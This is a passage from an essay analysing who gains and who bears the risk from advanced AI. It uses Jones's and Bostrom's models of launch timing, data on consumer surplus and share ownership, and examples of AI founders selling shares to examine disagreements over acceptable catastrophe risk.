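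His broader conclusion still holds if the surveyed researchers are roughly right, since 5% and 10% were their median estimates. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, using standard cost-benefit analysis, that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

But in Jones's models one typical person decides for everyone. Barnett can therefore use the growth model to show which risks are worth taking, but not that competing developers would take only those risks. Jones doubts that they would, and ends the spending paper by pointing to "huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs".

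### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) counts years of life rather than consumption. He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die in surgery, but without it the disease will kill them. Bostrom objects to writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically.

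The comparison with surgery fits in that doing nothing is also dangerous, but it fits less well in other ways. When an operation fails, the patient's family and friends survive. A patient can also refuse surgery, but nobody could refuse the risk from AI. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationism he sees in the paper "abhorrent".

Bostrom's simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for the rest of their lives. They could then expect to live another 1,400 years. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

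(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the comparison would be between 60 years and 40, and the threshold would fall to 33.3%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 66.7%.

The 97% therefore comes almost entirely from the 1,400. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a forum where people often debate AI risk, Bostrom said he had picked the 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the danger is high, because some opponents of AI had suggested otherwise.

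The simple model also gives a year of life in the distant future the same value as next year. In later models Bostrom tries discounting the future by 3% a year. Applying his equations to the choice between now and never then gives a threshold of about 44%. He also accepts that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although this bet is exactly fair in the simple model.

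This way of counting is a problem for Barnett, who relies on developers' fear of their own deaths to make them careful. An executive who expects to die in 30 years without superintelligence, and hopes to live for centuries with it, has a selfish reason to take a large risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already been surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk.

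### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient can sometimes postpone surgery until a better method is available. Bostrom's next model allows for this by having safety research reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. In the meantime, people continue to die at the ordinary rate. To maximise life expectancy, society should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate of 1 in 40, m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400, and r is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. The launch risks in the table follow from his equations, and the waiting times are his own results.

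| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 5% risk | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Suppose the risk falls by a tenth each year and has reached 19%. Another year of research would remove about two percentage points. But a typical person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, and so of missing an 81% chance of a very long life. That expected loss is about as large as the gain from the research, so there is no longer any reason to wait. Waiting is worthwhile for longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little when safety improves very slowly, and the work is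 soon done when it improves very fast.

These results are for an average person, and Bostrom finds that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch. The results also depend on how people value the future. If the initial risk is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait before launch from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to zero.

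Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it.

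The advice depends on rates of progress that he assumed. Amodei's remark that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers gives those rates some support. However, any company would find it difficult to pause for 1.3 years alone. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so a rival would catch up long before the pause ended.

A pause whose length depends on what researchers find would be better still. In another scenario, Bostrom adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, and developers launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. On average, the tests lengthen the wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduce the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

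If people could live much longer without superintelligence, there would be less reason to hurry. In Bostrom's scenario with fast early progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. One commenter on LessWrong complained that he had treated this possibility as a side issue and not estimated how likely it was. The complaint is fair, because longer lives count in favour of taking the risk only if people cannot get them more safely. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far.

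He also advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". A badly designed pause, for example, could push research into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. These dangers are real, and they are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they do not make a launch at 19% risk any safer.

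### The dispute over the 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A LessWrong commenter applied this to a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. In the simple model, this is exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. The commenter argued that most people would find the first launch abhorrent, so they should not accept the second. The second looks even worse if people not yet born count, since the 3% who survive the first could have descendants. The commenter also calculated that giving up 10% of one's life expectancy for future generations would extend an eight-month delay to 11 years.

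Bostrom replied that he had not meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy rises if the risk is below that level. It leaves out how the years are distributed and whether later years are worth less, so he built other models. He added that killing part of the population by lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected results were the same. A lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives.

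The commenter replied that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If safety improves by 10% a year, for instance, the best time to launch is when the risk is 19%. In the model, that is equivalent to killing 19% of people so that the rest can live for centuries.

The two bargains offer each person the same odds if the lottery is random. But after the lottery, 3% of people owe their long lives to a project that killed everyone else. In the gamble, everyone shares the same fate, so nobody profits from another person's death. This difference comes from overlap, and it explains why someone might reject the lottery as unjust without rejecting the gamble for the same reason.

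They could still reject the gamble because it will probably kill them and everyone they know. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people consider extinction worse. Complete overlap removes the conflict between those who gain and those who are harmed, but it does not show that deployment is worth the risk. By Jones's figures, a society with a coefficient of 2 should refuse a 10% risk if AI would only make it richer, even if everyone shared the wealth equally.

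## Differences in wealth and in the share of the gains

The typical person in Jones's models gets an average share of everything AI brings. Real people can gain as users, as shareholders and as workers, and few get an average share of all three. In the United States, more than half of adults use AI, but most of the wealth from owning AI companies goes to a small minority, and economists disagree about how AI has affected jobs.

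### What users gain

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures leave out most of the value users get. Economists call the missing part consumer surplus, the value of a product to its users beyond what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it by asking about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The shares of people who refused each amount form a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

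That average was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying it by 115 million adult users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in 2025. The same team's update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, gives a figure of $183 billion for July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the value per user had fallen slightly.

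Companies collect much less than this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on such tools in 2025, about an eighth of what American users alone gained that year, though this comparison leaves out sales to businesses. Two of the same economists earlier compared an estimated $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024 with about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI at four leading companies (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). Both results fit Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little of the value they create and support Barnett's premise that the benefits spread well beyond the developers.

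Users do not share this value evenly. Half of them would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less, so this half receives less than 5% of the total. Another 12% of respondents refused even $500. If AI is worth exactly $500 a month to each of them, they account for nearly half of the total. These respondents are not especially rich. How much people valued the tools was most closely related to how often they used them. It was only weakly related to income, and the survey detected no relationship with having a college degree.

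The survey's estimate is uncertain because people may misjudge what they would accept in a hypothetical deal, and those who answer online surveys may like technology more than most. The estimate also leaves out any harm AI does to users or others. It does not cover the 44% of American adults who did not use generative AI in late 2025, although some of them may benefit indirectly, for example from research that AI has sped up.

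### Who owns the companies

Anthropic's seven co-founders together still owned about 10% of the company in September 2026, or roughly 1.4% each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The company went public on 19 November at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion and each founder's stake at about $20 billion. Amazon then owned 14.6% and Google 13.4%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts their combined paper profit at about $260 billion.

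As of October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47% (OpenAI, *Our structure*). One of those investors, the Japanese group SoftBank, had invested $64.6 billion by November 2026 and held about 13% (Sina, 2026, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*). Ownership of SpaceX, the parent of the AI company xAI, is more concentrated. Elon Musk has a 48.4% stake, which was worth nearly $907 billion in August, though some of the shares were still subject to vesting conditions (Chowdhury, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*).

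Amazon, Google and Microsoft have millions of shareholders of their own, so part of these gains reaches ordinary savers. In 2022, 58% of American families owned some shares, directly or through a fund or retirement account (The Motley Fool). But most of them owned very little. In early 2026, the poorer half of households by wealth held 1.1% of shares and mutual funds, and the next 40% held 11.6% (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026). That leaves 87.3% for the richest tenth.

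American households' portfolios gained $10.3 trillion in 2025 as share prices rose, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). If households gained in proportion to what they owned, those in the richest tenth gained nearly $700,000 each on average and those in the poorer half about $1,700. AI was only one cause of the rise, though CBS News' *Wealth inequality in America just hit its widest gap* describes AI investment as a large one. If share prices fell, the richest tenth would lose the most money.

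Dividing $10.3 trillion by $183 billion does not show how much more owners gain than users, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect over many years, while the consumer surplus covers one year. Still, an investor who wants a return of 5% a year from a company worth $1.5 trillion needs it to earn about $75 billion a year eventually. That is a lot for one company when American users currently get $183 billion a year from all AI tools together. Investors must therefore expect AI to become far more valuable, or expect its developers to keep more of the value than past innovators did.

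### Jobs and wages

The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of occupations that AI is likely to affect, such as software engineering and customer service. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 in these jobs fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The economists blame AI, which they think replaces beginners' tasks most easily. But a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank at the University of Pittsburgh found that hiring for such jobs had begun to weaken before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI may have deepened a decline that something else started.

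Economists also disagree about whether AI has made the whole economy more productive, which broad wage increases would require. The review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* cites a model by Daron Acemoglu in which AI raises productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years. The economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that revised national statistics were starting to show a gain. Brynjolfsson agrees, because output grew strongly in late 2025 while official estimates of job growth fell by about 403,000. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* cautions that spending on data centres might explain the growth, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

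Even if Brynjolfsson is right, more output from fewer workers mainly benefits owners and the workers who keep their jobs. A graduate who would have started on $50,000 a year and cannot find work has lost far more than the $1,500 a year that chatbots are worth to an average user. This graduate would die in an extinction like everyone else, but has so far lost from AI on balance. The overlap argument does not describe such people unless later benefits, such as better medicine, make up for their losses.

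### Does wealth make people more careful?

If Anthropic kept 2.2% of the value it created, a founder with 1.4% of the company would receive about 0.03% of the total gain. That is about 2.5 million times the founder's share of the deaths in an extinction (one in eight billion). In money terms, the founder seems to have far too much reason to accept the risk, though another billion dollars does little for someone who already has twenty. Jones points out that richer people should be less willing to gamble with their lives for higher consumption.

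In Jones's growth model, people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth more than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the cutoff is 10. The table applies this rule to people whose consumption starts at different levels but would grow at the same rate.

| Consumption compared with the average American's | Value of a year of life, coefficient 1 | Years of AI accepted | Value of a year of life, coefficient 2 | Years of AI accepted |
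|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.3 | 47 | 2.5 | 11 |
| The same | 6 | 40 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 10 times | 8.3 | 17 | 69 | None |
| 1,000 times | 12.9 | None | 6,999 | None |

With a coefficient of 1, the value of a year of life is 6 plus the natural logarithm of relative consumption. For someone 1,000 times richer than average, that is 6 + 6.9 = 12.9. This is above the cutoff, so this person would want to stop AI at once. With a coefficient of 2, anyone who consumes more than about $63,000 a year would want to stop it.

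The model gives implausible results for poor people. With a coefficient of 2, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to keep living. Jones's general point about the poor is more believable. Extra income would change their lives the most, so they might accept more risk to get it, although they are the least likely to own shares in the companies that would provide it.

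A rich person might still accept the risk if their own consumption grew faster than everyone else's. If it grew by 15% a year, the cutoff for the person who is 1,000 times richer would rise to 15, and they would accept about 14 years of AI and a 13% chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, no plausible growth rate would be enough. Founders' consumption also probably doesn't depend much on their companies. Someone with $20 billion who spent 2% of it a year would already consume 10,000 times as much as the average American.

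If very rich developers take too much risk for their own benefit, they probably do it for power, fame or a place in history rather than for consumption. Suppose that building the first superintelligence would make a founder's life 20% better without raising their consumption. The founder would accept a risk of death of up to one in six, since 0.2/1.2 is about 17%. For society, these gains are a worse reason to take risks than income is. They add little or nothing to the total gain, because only one company can be first and one person's power usually comes at someone else's expense.

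Philanthropy can have a similar effect. All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. A second $20 billion would hardly improve a founder's own life, but it might pay for almost as many vaccines as the first. A founder who wants to fund vaccines therefore has reason to care about each extra dollar, as a company does. But that founder presumably also cares whether strangers die in a catastrophe, so generosity strengthens both the reason to seek more money and the reason to avoid a catastrophe.

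The table uses the same risk aversion coefficient for rich and poor people, but people who found companies may be unusually fond of risk, and becoming rich does not necessarily make them cautious. A founder who expects to survive a lesser disaster in a bunker would also have less to fear than the model implies. Wealth by itself therefore supports Barnett's argument, but we can infer little from it about the particular people who have become rich by building AI.

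### Investors who own a little of everything

Large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds may have better incentives than founders. Investors call a fund a "universal owner" if it is so large and diversified that it owns a slice of the whole economy. Universal Asset Owners' *Universal Owners* explains that such a fund usually owns shares both in the company that causes an externality and in the companies that suffer from it. Moving its money to other companies would not protect the fund from a disaster that hits the whole market, so it has a financial reason to prevent one.

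Suppose a pension fund has 2% of its money in an AI company. A risky launch would raise the company's value by 20% but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would halve the value of everything the fund owns. The fund would gain 0.4% if the launch went well, but its expected loss is 0.5%, so it should oppose the launch. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company would gain 20%, with an expected loss of at most 1%. Diversification makes the fund more cautious because it shrinks the fund's gain relative to its loss, which brings its share of the gains closer to its share of the losses.

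The fund's caution depends on AI being a small part of its portfolio. UAO Fiduciary's *AI concentration risk* warns that a few AI companies now dominate the share indexes that many funds follow. If AI-related shares made up 40% of the fund and the launch raised all their prices by 20%, the fund would gain 8% and should support the launch.

Even a fund that wanted to restrain a developer would often lack the votes to do it. Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Amazon and Google have no votes at all. In its filing, the company warns public shareholders that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). But if most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the way the public voted, and a separate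 trust, whose members have no financial stake through it, elects a majority of the board. Arrangements that give some shares extra votes featured in 41% of American stock market listings in 2025, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

A fund could refuse to buy the shares, but this would put little pressure on a company that already has plenty of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before the sale. Index funds also have to buy whatever the index includes. If large investors did gain the power to make rival AI companies slow down together, they could also use it to make those companies raise prices together.

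Most people also have almost no stake in these funds. Voting power depends on the amount invested, so even if every share carried one vote, the richest tenth of American households would have 87% of the votes and the poorer half about 1%. Traditional pensions, which promise a fixed income in retirement, are distributed much more equally. The richest thousandth of households owns about a quarter of all shares (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026) but only 1.6% of the rights to such pensions (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026). However, the employer who promised the income usually has to cover any investment losses, and the future pensioners rarely decide how the fund votes.

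Universal owners also count only financial damage. An epidemic that killed ten million people in poor countries might barely move share prices. A fund concerned only with returns would then have no reason to object to the AI system that made the epidemic possible, but it would care a great deal about a week-long failure of the American payments system.

### Sharing the gains more widely

Some proposals would give more people a stake in AI. Companies could make windfall commitments, promising to hand over part of any extraordinary profits. A government could put shares in AI companies into a public wealth fund and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes letting investors around the world own shares in the companies that build AGI.

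Anthropic made a voluntary commitment of this kind in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which announced a fund with 5% of the company's shares. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might give money to charities or directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs. At the price of the public sale, the fund was worth about $70 billion, and the 80% of the founders' shares that they have pledged to give away was worth another $112 billion. Divided equally among everyone alive, the two would come to about $23 each. Half of American users already get more than $138 of value from AI every year, so at present cheap chatbots do more to spread the gains than these gifts would. The gifts would matter much more if they went to the poorest people, or if the company became many times more valuable.

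Promised money can also take a long time to reach people. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation promised $25 billion for health and for helping society adapt to AI. It held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, but gave about $41 million in grants during the year, or about one dollar for every $4,000 it held (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)). Critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring feared that it would send profits meant for charity to investors and staff (Fortune, 2025). A public fund with legal rules about payments would be more dependable than a company's promise, but a fund set up by one country would probably pay only that country's residents. Americans make up about 4% of the people whom a global catastrophe would threaten.

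Sharing the gains is fairer to people who face the danger, because they get more in return, but it does not make the AI systems safer and has only a small effect on developers' incentives. The developer in the earlier example, whose share of the gains was ten times its share of the losses, accepted a 9.2% risk where society would accept 1%. If a public fund took a fifth of its gains, the developer would still accept a 7.5% risk, and Anthropic's fund takes much less than a fifth.

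The effect on everyone else's attitude to risk could be larger. Suppose AI carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction and left a typical person's consumption unchanged. In Jones's model, that person would want to stop it at once. A dividend that raised their consumption by 5% a year would not change their mind, because a year of life is worth more than the cutoff of 5. But if the dividend raised it by 10% a year, a person with a coefficient of 1 would accept 40 years of AI and a one-third chance of extinction, even though the yearly risk would still be 1%.

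A person who changes their mind for this reason is not necessarily making a mistake, since they would be better off if things went well. But people could easily give the money too much weight, because a dividend arrives every year and a catastrophe may give no sign until it happens. A government that paid for pensions out of AI profits would have a similar problem, because it would lose revenue whenever it told a company to slow down, and voters would notice the smaller payments at once.

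A public fund could do more about the danger if its shares came with real votes. It would then be a universal owner in which every citizen had an equal stake, unlike today's pension funds, and it could press companies to be careful on behalf of people who own nothing else. A commenter on the open investment proposal said they would accept it if regulators made companies spend most of the new investment on safety research rather than on enriching shareholders, and if existing owners' stakes shrank drastically. The spending rule might lower the risk, but it would leave less money for dividends.

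## Differences in timing: who gains first and who has most years to lose

Two people who benefit equally from AI and face the same chance of dying from it can still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking if one has ten years left to live and the other has sixty. People can also disagree because some benefit this year, while the danger may be decades away.

### Ten years left or sixty

Suppose successful AI would add 20 years to every life, and a failure would kill everyone at once. If p is the probability of failure, a person with n years left can expect a longer life with AI when

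(1 − p) × (n + 20) > n

which is true for any p below 20 / (n + 20). The last column of the table applies a discount rate of 3%, so that each year of life counts about 3% less than the year before it.

| Years left without AI | Highest risk accepted | Highest risk accepted, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 88% |
| 10 | 67% | 56% |
| 40 | 33% | 16% |
| 60 | 25% | 8% |

If the launch carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, the person with ten years left should want it and the person with sixty should oppose it. Both would gain 20 years if it succeeded and die if it caused a catastrophe, so neither imposes the risk on an outside group. But 20 more years would triple the first person's remaining life and lengthen the second person's by only a third. Discounting future years widens the gap, because the younger person's extra years would not begin for 60 years.

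Age matters much less to this choice when the gain is enormous. If success brought a life expectancy of 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model, the person with ten years left would accept any risk below 99.3% and the person with sixty any risk below 95.7%. They would disagree mainly about how long to wait.

### Who should want an early launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. Other things being equal, he thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. He thinks the same of people who are more willing to take risks with their years of life.

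Poverty can raise the highest acceptable risk because a successful launch could improve a poor person's life more. If the person with sixty years left is poor, and AI would add 20 years and make every year four times as good, the highest acceptable risk rises from 25% to 81%. That is more than the 67% for a comfortable person with ten years left, so a young poor person could have more reason to hurry than an old comfortable one.

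Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this shortens the best delay, because the badly off have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick among them may die before the odds improve. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest.

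The effect also depends on what counts as being badly off when it comes to length of life. Bostrom considers four answers.

| What makes someone badly off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Having few years left | The old and the sick | Shortens it |
| Having lived few years so far | The young | Tends to lengthen it |
| Having a short life in total | In rich countries, older people more than the young | Shortens it in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
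| Dying before about 70 | The young, who may not get that far | Lengthens it considerably |

Bostrom rejects the second answer with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a treatment that would let whoever receives it live to 50. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim just because the child has lived fewer years.

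The fourth answer, which he calls the "full cup" view, is that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On this view, a healthy 30-year-old facing a launch with a 5% risk would lose, on average, two of the 40 years that matter most, while an 80-year-old would lose almost nothing. The very long lives that AI might bring would also count for little, although better lives would still count.

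Bostrom thinks this view appeals to people because they associate old age with pain, loneliness and declining abilities, which AI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living even when ill, but it isn't evidence about whether a person's 300th year would be worth as much as their 30th. Someone could reject a cutoff at 70 and still think that a person who dies at 25 has lost more than one who dies at 85, which would be a reason for a somewhat longer delay.

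### Relatives, and people who can afford to wait

People also care about one another. Bostrom says an old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and young people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

Even so, such concern can settle disagreements within a family. Suppose a grandparent has ten years left, a grandchild has sixty, and each values the other's years as much as their own. Together they have 70 years without AI and 110 with it if it goes well, so both should accept any risk below 36%. This limit is nearer to the grandchild's original 25% than to the grandparent's 67%, because the grandchild has more years to lose. Most people care less about strangers, so the conflict between generations as a whole would remain.

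Bostrom also warns that what people say they want may not match these interests. They may disagree about the risk, or want an early launch for glory, profit or influence.

A critic on LessWrong objected that the argument for accepting high risks suits an 80-year-old who does not care about younger relatives, or someone over 60 with cancer, better than it suits everyone alive. A defender of the paper replied that Bostrom's later models are more cautious and that he openly discusses differences between age groups.

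The objection fails if AI is the only way to live for 1,400 years, because even the person with sixty years left should then accept a very high risk. It is much stronger if the young have another way to live longer. Suppose ordinary medicine will give 20 extra years to anyone still alive in 30 years, and AI would offer only the same 20. The person with sixty years left will get those years anyway, so they should accept no risk from AI. The person with ten years left will die before the treatment arrives, so they should accept a risk of up to 67%. Bostrom points out that a prioritarian might give extra weight to people who would just miss the treatment, and so favour an earlier launch. But that would put the young at risk for the sake of the old, and the young would have good reason to object.

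### Selling shares before the danger arrives

People who build AI can turn their expected gains into money long before anyone knows whether the technology is safe. When Anthropic went public in November, each of its seven co-founders sold about 3.4 million shares for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). This was about 1.4% of each founder's stake, and each kept shares worth about $19 billion. They can sell another 29% about 180 days after the listing.

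MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that other directors and officers, along with current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offering price of $83, but it is not known how many were sold. Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026) puts the total holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders' stakes, the average for everyone else is about $17 million.

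OpenAI's staff have sold shares without a public listing. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) lists sales of $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026, when the company bought the shares itself. HODL FM, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that more than 600 people took part in the October 2025 sale and received about $11 million each on average. More than 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million.

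The option to sell early changes what a risky project is worth to the people working on it, even though these sales do not show that the sellers expect a disaster. People sell shares to pay taxes or buy a house, and it is sensible not to keep a whole fortune in one company. Some Anthropic employees seem to have kept their shares before the listing because they hoped for a better price afterwards.

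A 40-year-old engineer might have 40 years left and value each of them at $250,000, or $10 million in all. A new model would let the engineer sell $300,000 of shares in two years, but it carries a 5% chance of killing everyone. If the catastrophe happened immediately, the engineer's expected loss would be $500,000, so they should refuse to build the model.

If the catastrophe happened in 30 years, the engineer would be 70 and would lose only ten years of life. Their expected loss would fall to $125,000, so building the model would be worth it to them even without discounting. A child who is ten today would be 40 and would lose 40 years. The table gives the present value of each person's gains and losses, treating each loss as a single sum incurred in year 30.

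| Yearly discount rate | Engineer's gain from the shares | Engineer's expected loss | Child's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300,000 | $125,000 | $500,000 |
| 3% | $283,000 | $51,000 | $206,000 |
| 10% | $248,000 | $7,200 | $29,000 |

At a discount rate of 10%, the engineer would take the money even if the catastrophe were certain. Companies often use rates about that high to judge investments. At 10%, a company would count a $1 trillion liability 30 years from now as only $57 billion today. A politician who will leave office in four years has a similar reason to prefer growth now to safety later.

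The result depends heavily on how soon the danger comes. If the catastrophe came in five years, the engineer would lose 35 years of life. The expected loss would be $438,000 without discounting, $377,000 at a 3% discount rate and $272,000 at 10%, all more than the gain. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for insiders who expect any catastrophe within a few years, as some apparently do, and weakest for slow dangers such as a gradual loss of human influence. Much larger payments could still outweigh the expected loss, although people who receive $11 million probably also value their lives at more than $10 million.

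In Bostrom's models, the danger comes at launch and most of the extra years come much later, so discounting the future usually makes people want to wait. He finds that it can have the opposite effect if life would become much better straight after the launch, because impatient people do not want to put off the improvement. For the engineer, the gain comes first and the danger later, so discounting favours going ahead.

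Ordinary users are in a milder version of the engineer's position, since they enjoy cheap chatbots now and may face the danger later. Future generations would get none of these early gains and could lose everything.

### What a seller escapes

Someone who sells their shares avoids any later fall in the price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had dropped to $81.91 by the close on 24 November. According to Novaknown, this reduced the value of each founder's remaining stake by about $7 billion but did not affect the $280 million they had already received. Shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, also fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

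A shareholder who sells can also avoid most of the cost of later lawsuits. If a court ordered an AI company to pay damages ten years from now, the cost would fall on the company and whoever owned its shares then. Former shareholders would usually pay nothing unless they had personally broken the law. Buyers who saw the lawsuit coming would pay less for the shares today, so the seller might bear part of the cost. But insiders usually know more than buyers about how good the company's safeguards are. Buyers also have little reason to pay less because of a risk of extinction, since no other investment would protect them from it.

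An engineer who has sold all their shares is as likely to die in an engineered pandemic as before, unless they spend the money on better protection. Early sales therefore weaken Barnett's point that developers would lose billions of dollars in equity, but not his point that they live in the same world as everyone else. Anthropic's founders still own almost all of their shares, so they have given up very little of their financial exposure so far.

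Selling did not reduce the founders' control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share that gives them 50.1% of the general vote has no economic rights. Founders who sold most of their ordinary shares could in principle keep making decisions whose financial consequences fell mainly on others.

A company could make its staff hold their shares for ten years instead of a few months, which would keep them exposed to falling prices and lawsuits for longer. But the longer holding period would also prolong their motive to oppose any pause that would lower the share price before they can sell.

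### When waiting helps

A delay is good for someone if it raises their chance of living to see a safe launch. Suppose a year of safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying during that year, so waiting raises their chance of seeing a safe launch from 90% to 90.9%. For someone with a 10% chance of dying during the year, waiting lowers that chance from 90% to 81.9%. That person would break even only if the research removed the risk of catastrophe entirely.

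People of all ages are more likely to agree on waiting when the risk is very high and falling fast. If a year's work would cut the risk from 80% to 50%, even a patient with a 50% chance of dying that year should want to wait, because waiting would raise their chance of living to see a safe launch from 20% to 25%.

The next table uses Bostrom's equations to work out the best wait for people with different life expectancies, starting from a risk of 50%.

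| Yearly fall in risk | 10 years left | 40 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 months | 9.4 years | 12.7 years |
| 50% | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

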